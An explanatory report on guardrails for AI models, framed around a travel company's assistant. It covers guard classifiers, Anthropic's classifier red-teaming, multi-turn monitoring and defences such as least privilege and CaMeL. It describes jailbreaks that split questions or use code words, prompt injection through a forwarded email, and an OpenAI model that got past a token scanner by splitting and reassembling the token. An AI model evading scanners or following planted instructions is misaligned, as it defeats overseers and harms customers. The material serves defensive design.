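A guard model that reasons still depends on its training data. The version of ARBITER trained on the WildGuardMix dataset wrongly flagged 6.2% of the safe prompts in that dataset and 38.5% of those in AEGIS 2.0. The most likely reason is that the people who labelled the two datasets used different standards for what counts as safe. The travel company would have to measure how often the model wrongly flags its own customers' safe prompts.

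The results in this table come from different tests, so they can't rank the models.

| Guard model | Parameters | What it reads | What it returns | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Surdeanu's largest classifier | 304 million | A prompt | Safe or unsafe, with the words responsible | F1 of 87.5 on AEGIS 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | A conversation and a list of harms | Safe or unsafe, with categories | F1 of 83.3 on XSTest |
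| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | A prompt or reply | Safe, controversial or unsafe | 94.9% of harmful prompts caught (8 billion version) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | About 20 or 120 billion | Any text and a written policy | A verdict with reasoning | F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat (smaller version) |
| ARBITER | 8 billion | A prompt | Safe or unsafe, with reasoning and key phrases | F1 of 87.2 on AEGIS 2.0 |

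### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses guard models called Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their main purpose is to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on most of the harmful questions in a domain.

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted content. Claude models use it to write training examples of both kinds, and software rewrites these in other languages, in ciphers and in the style of known jailbreaks. The guard model is trained on these examples and does not read the constitution at run time. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) describes an early version of the dataset with about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to get information about biological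 weapons and half were harmless. With this method, a company gets a fast classifier and can change the policy without hiring people to label thousands of new examples, though it still has to retrain the classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic made its guard system harder to beat and reduced the computation it needs. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The paper reports that this version refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

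### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Attackers exploited the separation between the 2025 design's input and output classifiers in two ways. Some broke a harmful question into pieces, scattered them through an innocent-looking text and had the model reassemble them. Each piece looked harmless to the input classifier. Others had the model write its answer in code words. The output classifier checked only the reply and couldn't interpret the code words without the prompt.

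These attacks can make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When two of them were tried on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard but harmless science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's solution was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt first and then keeps checking the reply, in the context of the prompt, as the model writes it. This lets the classifier see code words together with the text that defines them. Anthropic found that its existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so it used that classifier without any special training. But this classifier was larger than the old output classifier and had to read both the prompt and the reply, which increased the compute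 the safeguards needed by half.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. A *cascade* runs a lighter classifier first and sends only the suspicious exchanges to the heavier one. The first stage can tolerate more false positives, because if it flags a chemistry student's homework, the homework gets a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

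Cunningham and colleagues give the cost in their earlier paper, the one on re-using representations, as:

Cost = C₁ + f × C₂

A two-stage cascade uses C₁ + f × C₂ of compute on harmless traffic, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute each stage needs to check all of that traffic and f is the share passed to the second stage. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model was about a third the size of the second, and about 10% of traffic was passed on. If C₂ is 1, the total is about 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. With newer models and faster software, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of the compute that remained.

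OpenAI uses a cascade too. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out text on the topic, and Safety Reasoner then examines it. Even so, the company has used as much as 16% of its total computation for safety reasoning in some recent launches. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts, not just a topic.

In any cascade, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so an attacker who fools the first model, which uses less compute, also bypasses the second.

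### Reading the model's own activations

The protected model has already processed every word of the conversation, and a guard model can re-use that work. As a language model reads or writes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the *activations*. A *linear probe*, like the probes that Ye and colleagues trained on role tags, takes these numbers as its input. At token t it calculates:

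zₜ = w · hₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

Here hₜ is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The total, zₜ, is called a *logit*. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, pₜ, that the exchange is harmful.

A probe takes almost no computation. For a typical model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion operations.

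A probe that checks every token of a 1,000-token reply has 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to cut off a harmless answer. The researchers therefore average the logits over a sliding window of the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 harmless tokens each have a logit of −2 and one odd word has a logit of +8. On its own, that word gives a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average over the 16-token window is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%, so the reply continues. If all 16 tokens have a logit of +2, the average is +2 and the probability is 88%. Averaging therefore filters out isolated spikes but still catches dangerous instructions, which tend to run for many tokens.

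In the earlier paper, a probe that averaged over the entire text performed worse than the smallest separate guard model in the comparison, because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average over a long prompt. The newer probe also performed worse with very long windows. The live system uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running average and needs to store only one number.

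Training has a related problem. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, even if the harm begins only in the last paragraph. Take two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, since half of its examples with that opening carry the label "harmful". The researchers instead give each token's error a weight:

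weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions in the exchange, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens where the probe is confident of harm count most, and tokens that look harmless hardly count. The probe can therefore call the opening of an exchange harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later turns harmful. If it confidently flags a token in an exchange that stays harmless, the penalty is large.

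The probe did well on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeding. It was almost as good as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two also tended to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers did, much as Yang's text-matching rules and language-model judges had. The final system takes advantage of this. The probe watches everything, and when its score passes a threshold, the classifier examines the exchange as well. The system then combines their logits:

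z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

This design uses little compute because C₁ is now close to zero and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the classifier. The formula gives a total of about 0.055, an eighth of the 0.43 for the first cascade. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction, and a roughly 40-fold reduction compared with the exchange classifier.

The travel company could train a probe of its own only if it ran an open-weight model on its own servers.

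### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic gave outside red-teamers eight questions about these weapons and paid up to $35,000 for a jailbreak. A language model graded the answers. The researchers counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Cost relative to the old design | Share of real traffic refused |
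|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the old design's rate of vulnerabilities, but the numbers are very small. If the two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would turn up about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems, which all judge replies together with prompts, had a total of 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. This is better evidence that the approach works, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions along the way.

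The exchange classifier also took attackers longer to break. Against the old design, red-teamers found four attacks that got detailed answers to all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No one found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, though red-teamers did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

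The final system's reduction in computation is much more impressive than its drop in refusals. During a month on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which Anthropic compares with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of that original design refused only 0.073%, and the plain exchange classifier refused less than the final system does.

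Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss a universal jailbreak. The same caution applies to the final system, whose testers followed the same rules.

Some attacks can succeed without fooling a classifier. While building and testing these systems, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could also work as jailbreaks.

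## How can guardrails follow a whole conversation?

Many guard models check one message at a time, and Anthropic's exchange classifiers check a prompt together with its reply. Every message in a twenty-message conversation can pass its check even though the conversation as a whole breaks the company's rules.

### What single-message checks miss

Suppose the customer cancels her hotel in Lisbon and then writes "do that for the other one". A guard model that receives only her second message cannot judge the request, because the message does not specify the action or the booking. "The other one" could be her own hotel in Porto or her sister's booking. People often write like this. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks for a light laptop, adds a budget in the next message, and then writes "Not that one."

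In *CoSafe*, an early test of this problem, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,400 harmful questions that relied on references to earlier turns and put them to five open models. The attack success rate ranged from 13.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 56% for LLaMA2-Chat-7B. Those models are now old, and the test measured their own safety training rather than guardrails.

A customer can also split a request across several messages. If she asks for refunds of €150 for the flight, €40 for a bag and €60 for a seat, each request is below the €200 limit for refunds without human approval, but the total is €250. She may not be trying to get around the rule, and may just be remembering her expenses one by one.

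Topics and roles can change gradually too. A customer asks the assistant to recommend restaurants the way a local friend would. A few messages later she asks what her friend thinks of the airline, then whether her friend thinks she'd win compensation. If the assistant answers "Of course you would", as a friend might, it is making a promise on the company's behalf.

Finally, the assistant's memory can carry a claim from one conversation into another. For example, a customer mentions in March that she books travel for her whole office, and the assistant saves a note. In June, she asks for a colleague's itinerary. The note makes the request look routine, but nobody has checked that she books the office's travel.

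Developers have six main ways to deal with these problems.

| Remedy | What the guardrail works from | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message so far | Grows with each turn | Long conversations exceed the guard model's limit, and extra text can change its verdict |
| Sliding window | The last few messages | Fixed | Drops anything older |
| Running summary | Short notes, updated as the conversation goes on | An extra model call per update | Omissions and mistakes carry forward |
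| Cumulative risk score | A score for each turn, combined into one | Almost none if simple rules set the scores | Misses harm in innocent wording, and false alarms persist |
| Dialogue state | The current step of a task and the permitted next steps | Little computation but a lot of design work | Covers only the tasks that the developer planned for |
| Cross-session monitoring | Earlier conversations from the same user or account | Storage, and a loss of privacy | A new account starts with a clean record |

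### Giving the guard model the full history

Reading the whole conversation helps guard models catch misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested guard models on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts. In some of them, a user had split a harmful task into requests that each looked harmless. With the alarm threshold set to flag no more than 10% of harmless transcripts, the guard model caught 78% of the harmful ones when it received only the assistant's current message. It caught 94% when it also received the conversation so far but still judged the assistant's current action, and 96% when it was asked about the intent of all the requests together.

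However, that last version did very badly on prompt injection, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. The harmless transcripts in this part of the test contained the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, but the assistant had ignored those instructions. A guard model that looks for bad intent anywhere in the conversation will find it in both. The version that judged the assistant's actions caught 99.7% of the injections, so the travel company should have its guard model judge what the assistant is doing, using the history to interpret it.

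Pramod and colleagues also measured when the first alarm came. They counted it as well timed if it fell between the assistant's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that completed the attacker's goal. On the split requests, the first alarm was well timed in 43% of harmful transcripts for the version that judged actions and in 17% for the one that judged overall intent. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. For the travel company, this would be like freezing an account at the first €150 refund because more requests might follow.

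The guard models were also bad at recognising refusals. When the assistant refused the first harmful step, most of the models still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts. A single model wrote all the assistant's messages and tool results in this test, so the exact figures may not apply to real conversations.

The cost of a full history adds up quickly. If each turn adds k tokens and the guard model re-reads everything after every turn, then over n turns it processes:

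k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If the guard model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, it processes 63,000 tokens over 20 turns of 300 tokens each, compared with 6,000 if it reads each turn once. Software can store and reuse some of this work, but the application still has to cut any conversation that exceeds the guard model's maximum input length. If it drops the oldest messages without warning, the company may believe it is checking the full history when it is checking only the most recent messages.

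### Harmless documents can change the verdict

More context can also make a guard model worse. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries. Each model judged every query twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same. On average, it changed for 10.9% of queries, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of queries.

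The researchers ran a similar test on replies, keeping the reply fixed and adding the passages to the query. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single added passage was enough to cause most of the changes in the guard models' verdicts. Random passages also changed verdicts, though for most models less often than relevant ones. Giving the guard models instructions about the added context didn't help much, and neither did having the models that could reason do more reasoning.

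The travel company could respond by checking help pages separately and giving the guard model each customer's message without them. But if the assistant has just shown a customer a list of hotels from a help page and she writes "book the second one", the guard model needs that list to interpret her message.

### Windows, lists and summaries

A sliding window passes only the last few messages, perhaps six, to the guardrail, so the amount of processing per check stays fixed. That is usually enough context to interpret "do that for the other one", but not to connect a €150 refund at the start of a conversation with a €60 request twenty messages later.

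Another option is to shorten the conversation before the guardrail checks it. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) discarded the assistant's replies, put the user's messages in a bulleted list, and fine-tuned three guard models on these lists. For Qwen3Guard, the average input fell from 3,231 tokens to 173, and the share of multi-turn attacks it caught rose to 93.8%, compared with 54.9% for a version trained on full conversations. For Llama Guard 3, the share caught fell from 75.1% to 24.1%.

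The format of the list made a large difference. With numbers instead of bullets, Qwen3Guard caught only 33.6%. Before relying on this method, a company would need to test its exact combination of model and format and measure false alarms, which these percentages don't measure. Discarding the assistant's replies also removes context. If the assistant offers to cancel a booking and the customer answers "yes please", the list contains her answer but not the offer.

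A running summary can keep the important parts of both sides of the conversation, but a small change in wording can become permanent. If the customer says she is her office's travel manager and the summary records this as fact, every later check will start from a claim that nobody verified. An attacker's text in the conversation could also influence the model that writes the summary.

Quoting is safer than paraphrasing, though a quotation can still leave out something important. Pramod and colleagues tested a set-up that used one model call to pick quotations from the conversation history and a second to score them. Its first alarm was well timed in 50% of the transcripts with split requests, the best result of any set-up they tried with that model, but it needed two calls for every assistant message.

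### Adding up the risk

A company can also score each turn and combine the scores, most obviously by averaging them, perhaps with more weight on recent turns. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that averaging is basically flawed because repeating equally suspicious messages doesn't raise the score. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after two turns or twenty, so someone could send mildly suspicious messages all day without reaching an alarm threshold of 0.7.

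Corll instead starts from the highest score of any turn and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × (share of turns with a suspicious phrase) + bonuses

Suppose a phrase that raises mild suspicion scores 0.5. If all four messages in a conversation contain one, the total is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, which is over the threshold. If only one message does, the total is about 0.61 and the conversation continues. The bonuses apply when suspicious phrases fall into several categories, when scores keep rising, or when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The repetition bonus is 0.7, enough to trigger a block by itself, so it could block a customer who keeps pasting in the same long question because the assistant hasn't answered it.

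The formula uses simple text matching and needs no language model. On 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. But Corll built nearly all of the attacks from sentences in the same categories that the detector looks for, so the 90.8% is better evidence that the arithmetic works than that the formula would catch real attackers. On two other collections, where the attacks used innocent wording, it caught none of them.

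False alarms can last well after the topic has changed. In the example with four suspicious messages, four harmless ones lower the score only to 0.725, so the block remains. After six, the score is 0.68 and the customer can continue. If any single message scores 0.7 or more, the block never ends, because the peak score can't fall.

*THRD* (2026) describes a defence that does this on purpose. It raises the risk score when risk climbs over consecutive turns, and once it refuses one message, it refuses all later ones without checking them. The paper argues that in security-focused products, letting an attacker recover from a refusal is worse than an occasional false alarm. That may be right for a system that holds dangerous information. But at a travel company, a customer whose angry joke was refused could no longer use the chatbot to find out when her flight leaves. Letting old scores fade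 would help her, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

Choosing what to score is harder than it looks. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combined three signals:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic. Disclosure measures how much sensitive detail the model has revealed about each person or organisation. Compliance measures whether the model is refusing less often. The researchers tested the score on eight-turn attacks and on harmless conversations of the same length about similar topics. The score had an AUC of 0.598. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, the score flagged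 two thirds of the harmless conversations.

The score worked almost perfectly on two of the three kinds of attack. On the third, which collected facts about a person bit by bit, it usually ranked the harmless conversations as riskier than the attacks. These harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names and places than the attacks, so the software that detects personal details found more in them.

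GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general-purpose model, read the full transcripts and separated the two groups perfectly. A small neural network trained on the three signals and a few others had an AUC of 0.993. These synthetic conversations were probably quite easy, though. On attacks written by humans, the small network scored 0.919, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard 0.997 and a small Llama Guard 3 only 0.695. A good guard model that reads the whole transcript therefore looks like the better choice when the company can accept the delay. Computing the signals also takes time: 0.07 seconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in one with 128 turns.

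Mishra and colleagues kept the conversation lengths equal so that a program couldn't identify attacks just by counting messages. In a collection of 1,800 conversations based on *CoSafe*, such a program would get a perfect score, because every gradual attack has three user messages and every conversation in the comparison group has one.

### Keeping track of the task

For refunds, the travel company can use ordinary code instead of estimating risk from the wording. The code keeps a *dialogue state*, a record of the current task that includes the booking, whether the customer has proved who she is, and how much the company has already refunded. The developer also lists the permitted transitions. The assistant can go from finding a booking to checking the refund rules, then to asking for confirmation, and only then to paying. The dialogue rails in NeMo Guardrails work in a similar way.

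This solves the divided refund problem exactly. After refunds of €150 and €40, the code has a running total of €190, so it sends the €60 request to a human. It also makes "do that for the other one" safer if each confirmation applies to a single booking, because the assistant has to find the second booking, check who owns it and ask again. The record can list "travel manager" as something the customer has claimed but not proved.

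But real customers don't follow a diagram. They ask about two trips at once, change their minds, or stop halfway through to ask about the weather. Someone has to plan for this and decide when to reset the state. A list of refund steps also doesn't help when the assistant gives bad medical advice.

A language model can help write rules about what the assistant may say. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) starts with 100 conversations labelled as harmful or harmless, simulates dialogues based on them, and checks which rules they trigger. It then broadens rules that missed something, narrows those that raised false alarms, and merges duplicates. If a round of changes makes the results worse, it restores the earlier rules. The number of rules fell from 23 to 6, and the F1 score rose from 82 to 93.

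On 652 new conversations, Lattice's rules had an F1 of 91, compared with 87 for NeMo Guardrails, 66 for Llama Guard 3 and 48 for a keyword list. The comparison favours Lattice because it had learned from 100 examples labelled to the same standard as the test. Llama Guard had not learned from such examples, and Meta's categories of harm may differ from the dataset's.

Lattice can also keep updating its rules while they are in use. It looks for conversations that a general safety check flags but its own rules don't, generates adversarial variations on them, and revises the rules. On 100 conversations about a different subject, this raised F1 by 7 points from 86. It can't learn from harm that the general check also misses. The simulated dialogues used to build the rules were only three turns long, so these results are little evidence of how it would handle a conversation that goes wrong after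 fifty turns.

### When safeguards weaken over time

Long conversations also affect the model that the guardrails protect. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. In it, the company acknowledges that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened.

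A separate guard model that reads only the latest exchange avoids this problem because its input stays short, but it would miss the earlier messages that show the person is in danger.

OpenAI has since announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a new test made up of long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. It had also added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

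By 2026 the problem also affected agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, it disguised the token in pieces that the scanner didn't recognise and reassembled them later. Each step could look acceptable on its own.

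OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the agent's whole run. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the actions they missed to be low-severity.

The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is much less disruptive than refusing every later request, but it requires a user the company can trust. In the travel company's chat window, the user may be the attacker, so a member of staff would have to decide whether to continue.

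### Across conversations and accounts

Even a guard model that reads the full conversation can't help if the harmful request is spread over several conversations. *Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026) studied systems that check each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. In the tests, one language model adapted each question to the target's previous answer but sent it as an independent request. Commercial and open models varied widely in how well they resisted. The paper recommends combining the context of a whole session before judging it, which requires the application to work out which requests belong together.

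ChatGPT now carries some safety information from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. A specialised model writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

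In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It's hard to know how many unsafe responses remain because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a good average, but a mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

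*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to monitor users who may have sent hundreds of requests. A sliding window over a user's recent requests fails when enough harmless ones push the harmful ones out. The researchers therefore scored every request and kept each user's 30 most suspicious, however old those requests were. A second model call judged those 30 together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

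Large amounts of harmless traffic still caused many more false alarms with every classifier tested. The method also depends on linking requests to one person, which is harder if an attacker opens new accounts. The travel company could link refund requests by booking and payment card as well, since those are harder to replace than an email address. It would then have to store more data about all its customers, most of whom only want flight information.

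## What limits the damage when an assistant with tools is fooled?

Most of the guardrails described so far have to recognise an attack to stop it, and they all miss some attacks. A company can also limit in advance what its assistant can do, so that the limits hold even if an attack fools it completely.

Suppose a hotel cancels a customer's stay. She logs in to the travel company's website, forwards the hotel's message to the assistant and asks for the €120 refund mentioned in the email. Someone has planted instructions in that email that tell the assistant to refund €900 to a different bank account and send other customers' itineraries to an outside address. The guard model misses these instructions, and the assistant follows them.

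*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal of making it impossible for untrusted text to trigger an action with harmful side effects once an agent has read it.

### Limits outside the model

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. For instance, the refund tool can be designed to accept only a booking and an amount, and to always return the money to the card used for payment. It has no field for another bank account, so the assistant can't send the money there, no matter what it has read.

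A stricter version is the *action-selector* pattern. The model only matches the customer's request to an action on a fixed list, such as opening a refund form, and never reads the results, so text planted in an email can't influence it. This also means the assistant can't answer questions about the email.

Permissions can also grow without anyone noticing. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that an update may let a connection change records it could previously only read. OpenAI recommends keeping new abilities switched off until someone has reviewed them.

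To protect the itineraries, the booking system should take the customer's identity from her login and ignore any name the model supplies. It can then refuse requests for other people's bookings. The planted text could still cause the assistant to cancel the customer's own flight, because the assistant is acting within her session.

The existing check that a refund is no more than she paid also stops the €900 request, so the attacker can achieve at most a €120 refund to her own card. A daily cap on all refunds would limit the loss if someone planted text in a thousand emails. OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which here means in the payment system.

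A payment within the spending limit can still fall outside the task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew a software subscription that is about to lapse. The company permits the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a new contract. The travel assistant may therefore need a rule that lets it refund a hotel but not book a replacement.

Some assistants also write and run code, perhaps to add up a spreadsheet of expenses. That code should run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no payment credentials and no internet connection. Planted text might still corrupt the total, but the code couldn't reach the refund system.

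Finally, the company can restrict the routes by which data leaves. It could let the assistant email only the address on the booking. Data can also leave through images. When a chat window automatically loads an image, it sends a request to the image's server, and the web address in that request can contain private data. The chat window should therefore load images only from servers the company trusts.

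These limits cost honest customers very little. Hardly anyone needs a refund larger than the price of the booking.

### Asking a person to confirm

The travel company already refers refunds above €200 to a member of staff. The confirmation screen should take the amount, booking and destination directly from the payment system, because a fooled assistant could write a misleading summary.

People approve too much when they see too many requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may let unsafe actions through, and that even careful ones can miss private data hidden in invisible characters. The software developer Simon Willison makes a similar point about fatigue in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), citing Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing attack that year while jet-lagged.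 An employee who has to approve 300 refunds in a morning is unlikely to do better, so the company should let ordinary code approve routine refunds and ask a person only about unusual ones.

Removing confirmation altogether can make other flaws worse. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the assistant had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

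Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the reading then happened silently. Asking for confirmation would have given the user a chance to notice. A detector for planted instructions probably wouldn't have helped, since the tasks were the product's own. The product lacked a basic check on who was making the request, much like taking the customer's identity from her login.

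### Meta's Rule of Two

To steal data through an assistant, an outsider needs a way to give it instructions, private data it can access, and a way to get that data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An assistant that reads strangers' web pages can't leak private data if it has no access to any or has no way to send it out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

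- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Willison's third property covers only sending data out, while Meta's also covers attacks that seek a refund rather than someone's itinerary.

The travel assistant has all three properties. It has to read emails from strangers to run a support inbox, and it needs access to bookings to process refunds, so the remaining option is to restrict what it can do on its own. Meta makes the same choice for its own hypothetical travel assistant, where a human confirms every action, such as a reservation or deposit, and the assistant can open only web addresses from trusted sources.

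An agent can sometimes switch configuration partway through a task. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private records. It can also start a new session with an empty context. But if the new session loads notes from the old one, planted text can carry over, as it did when Greshake and colleagues reset their mock assistant.

The rule is useful early in a design because developers can apply it before they have written any code. But it doesn't distinguish a €5 refund to the original card from a €5,000 transfer to a stranger, and requiring confirmation for every refund would cause the fatigue that makes confirmation fail. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm blindly and that some background tasks have nobody available to ask, and it presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. If the refund tool already has strict limits,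 it would be hard to justify asking a person about every €120 refund.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Another approach is to let the assistant read the email but prevent the email from influencing which tools the assistant calls. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a *privileged* model, which has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model handles the quarantined model's answers only by reference, without reading them.

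If the quarantined model looks up an address in a document, planted text can still make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the data there without checking it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which counters this attack by tracking where each piece of data came from.

CaMeL starts with the trusted request. The privileged model reads the customer's message and a description of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the hotel refund, a simplified version might be:

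```
booking = get_customer_booking("hotel")
email = get_forwarded_email()
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the refund amount", email)
issue_refund(booking, amount)
```

The privileged model hasn't seen the email, so the planted text can't affect this program. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program line by line. On the third line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns a number. The planted text might make that model return 900 instead of 120, but it can't add a line that sends itineraries to anyone.

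The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it. The booking came from the customer's login, so it is labeled trusted. The amount came from the email, so it is labeled untrusted. Before each tool call, a small piece of code called a *policy* checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. This would stop the €900 refund, but also the legitimate €120 one. The travel company could instead allow an untrusted amount up to the price of the booking, or ask a person when the data is labelled untrusted.

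Someone has to write all these policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. The work is easier for the travel company, because it has few tools and its developers can write the rules for everyone. It is much harder for a general-purpose assistant that connects to anything a user owns.

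### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's main guarantee *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of the two-model design, also concludes that an injection can't add a call. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, because the model that writes the plan never reads it.

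The guarantee doesn't cover the data inside those calls. Labels and policies have to protect that data, so its security depends on how good the policies are.

Other designs offer parts of the same protection. In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether it is an invoice, so a malicious document can corrupt only its own result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that also labels data but chooses one action at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner. The paper reports a modest loss of usefulness.

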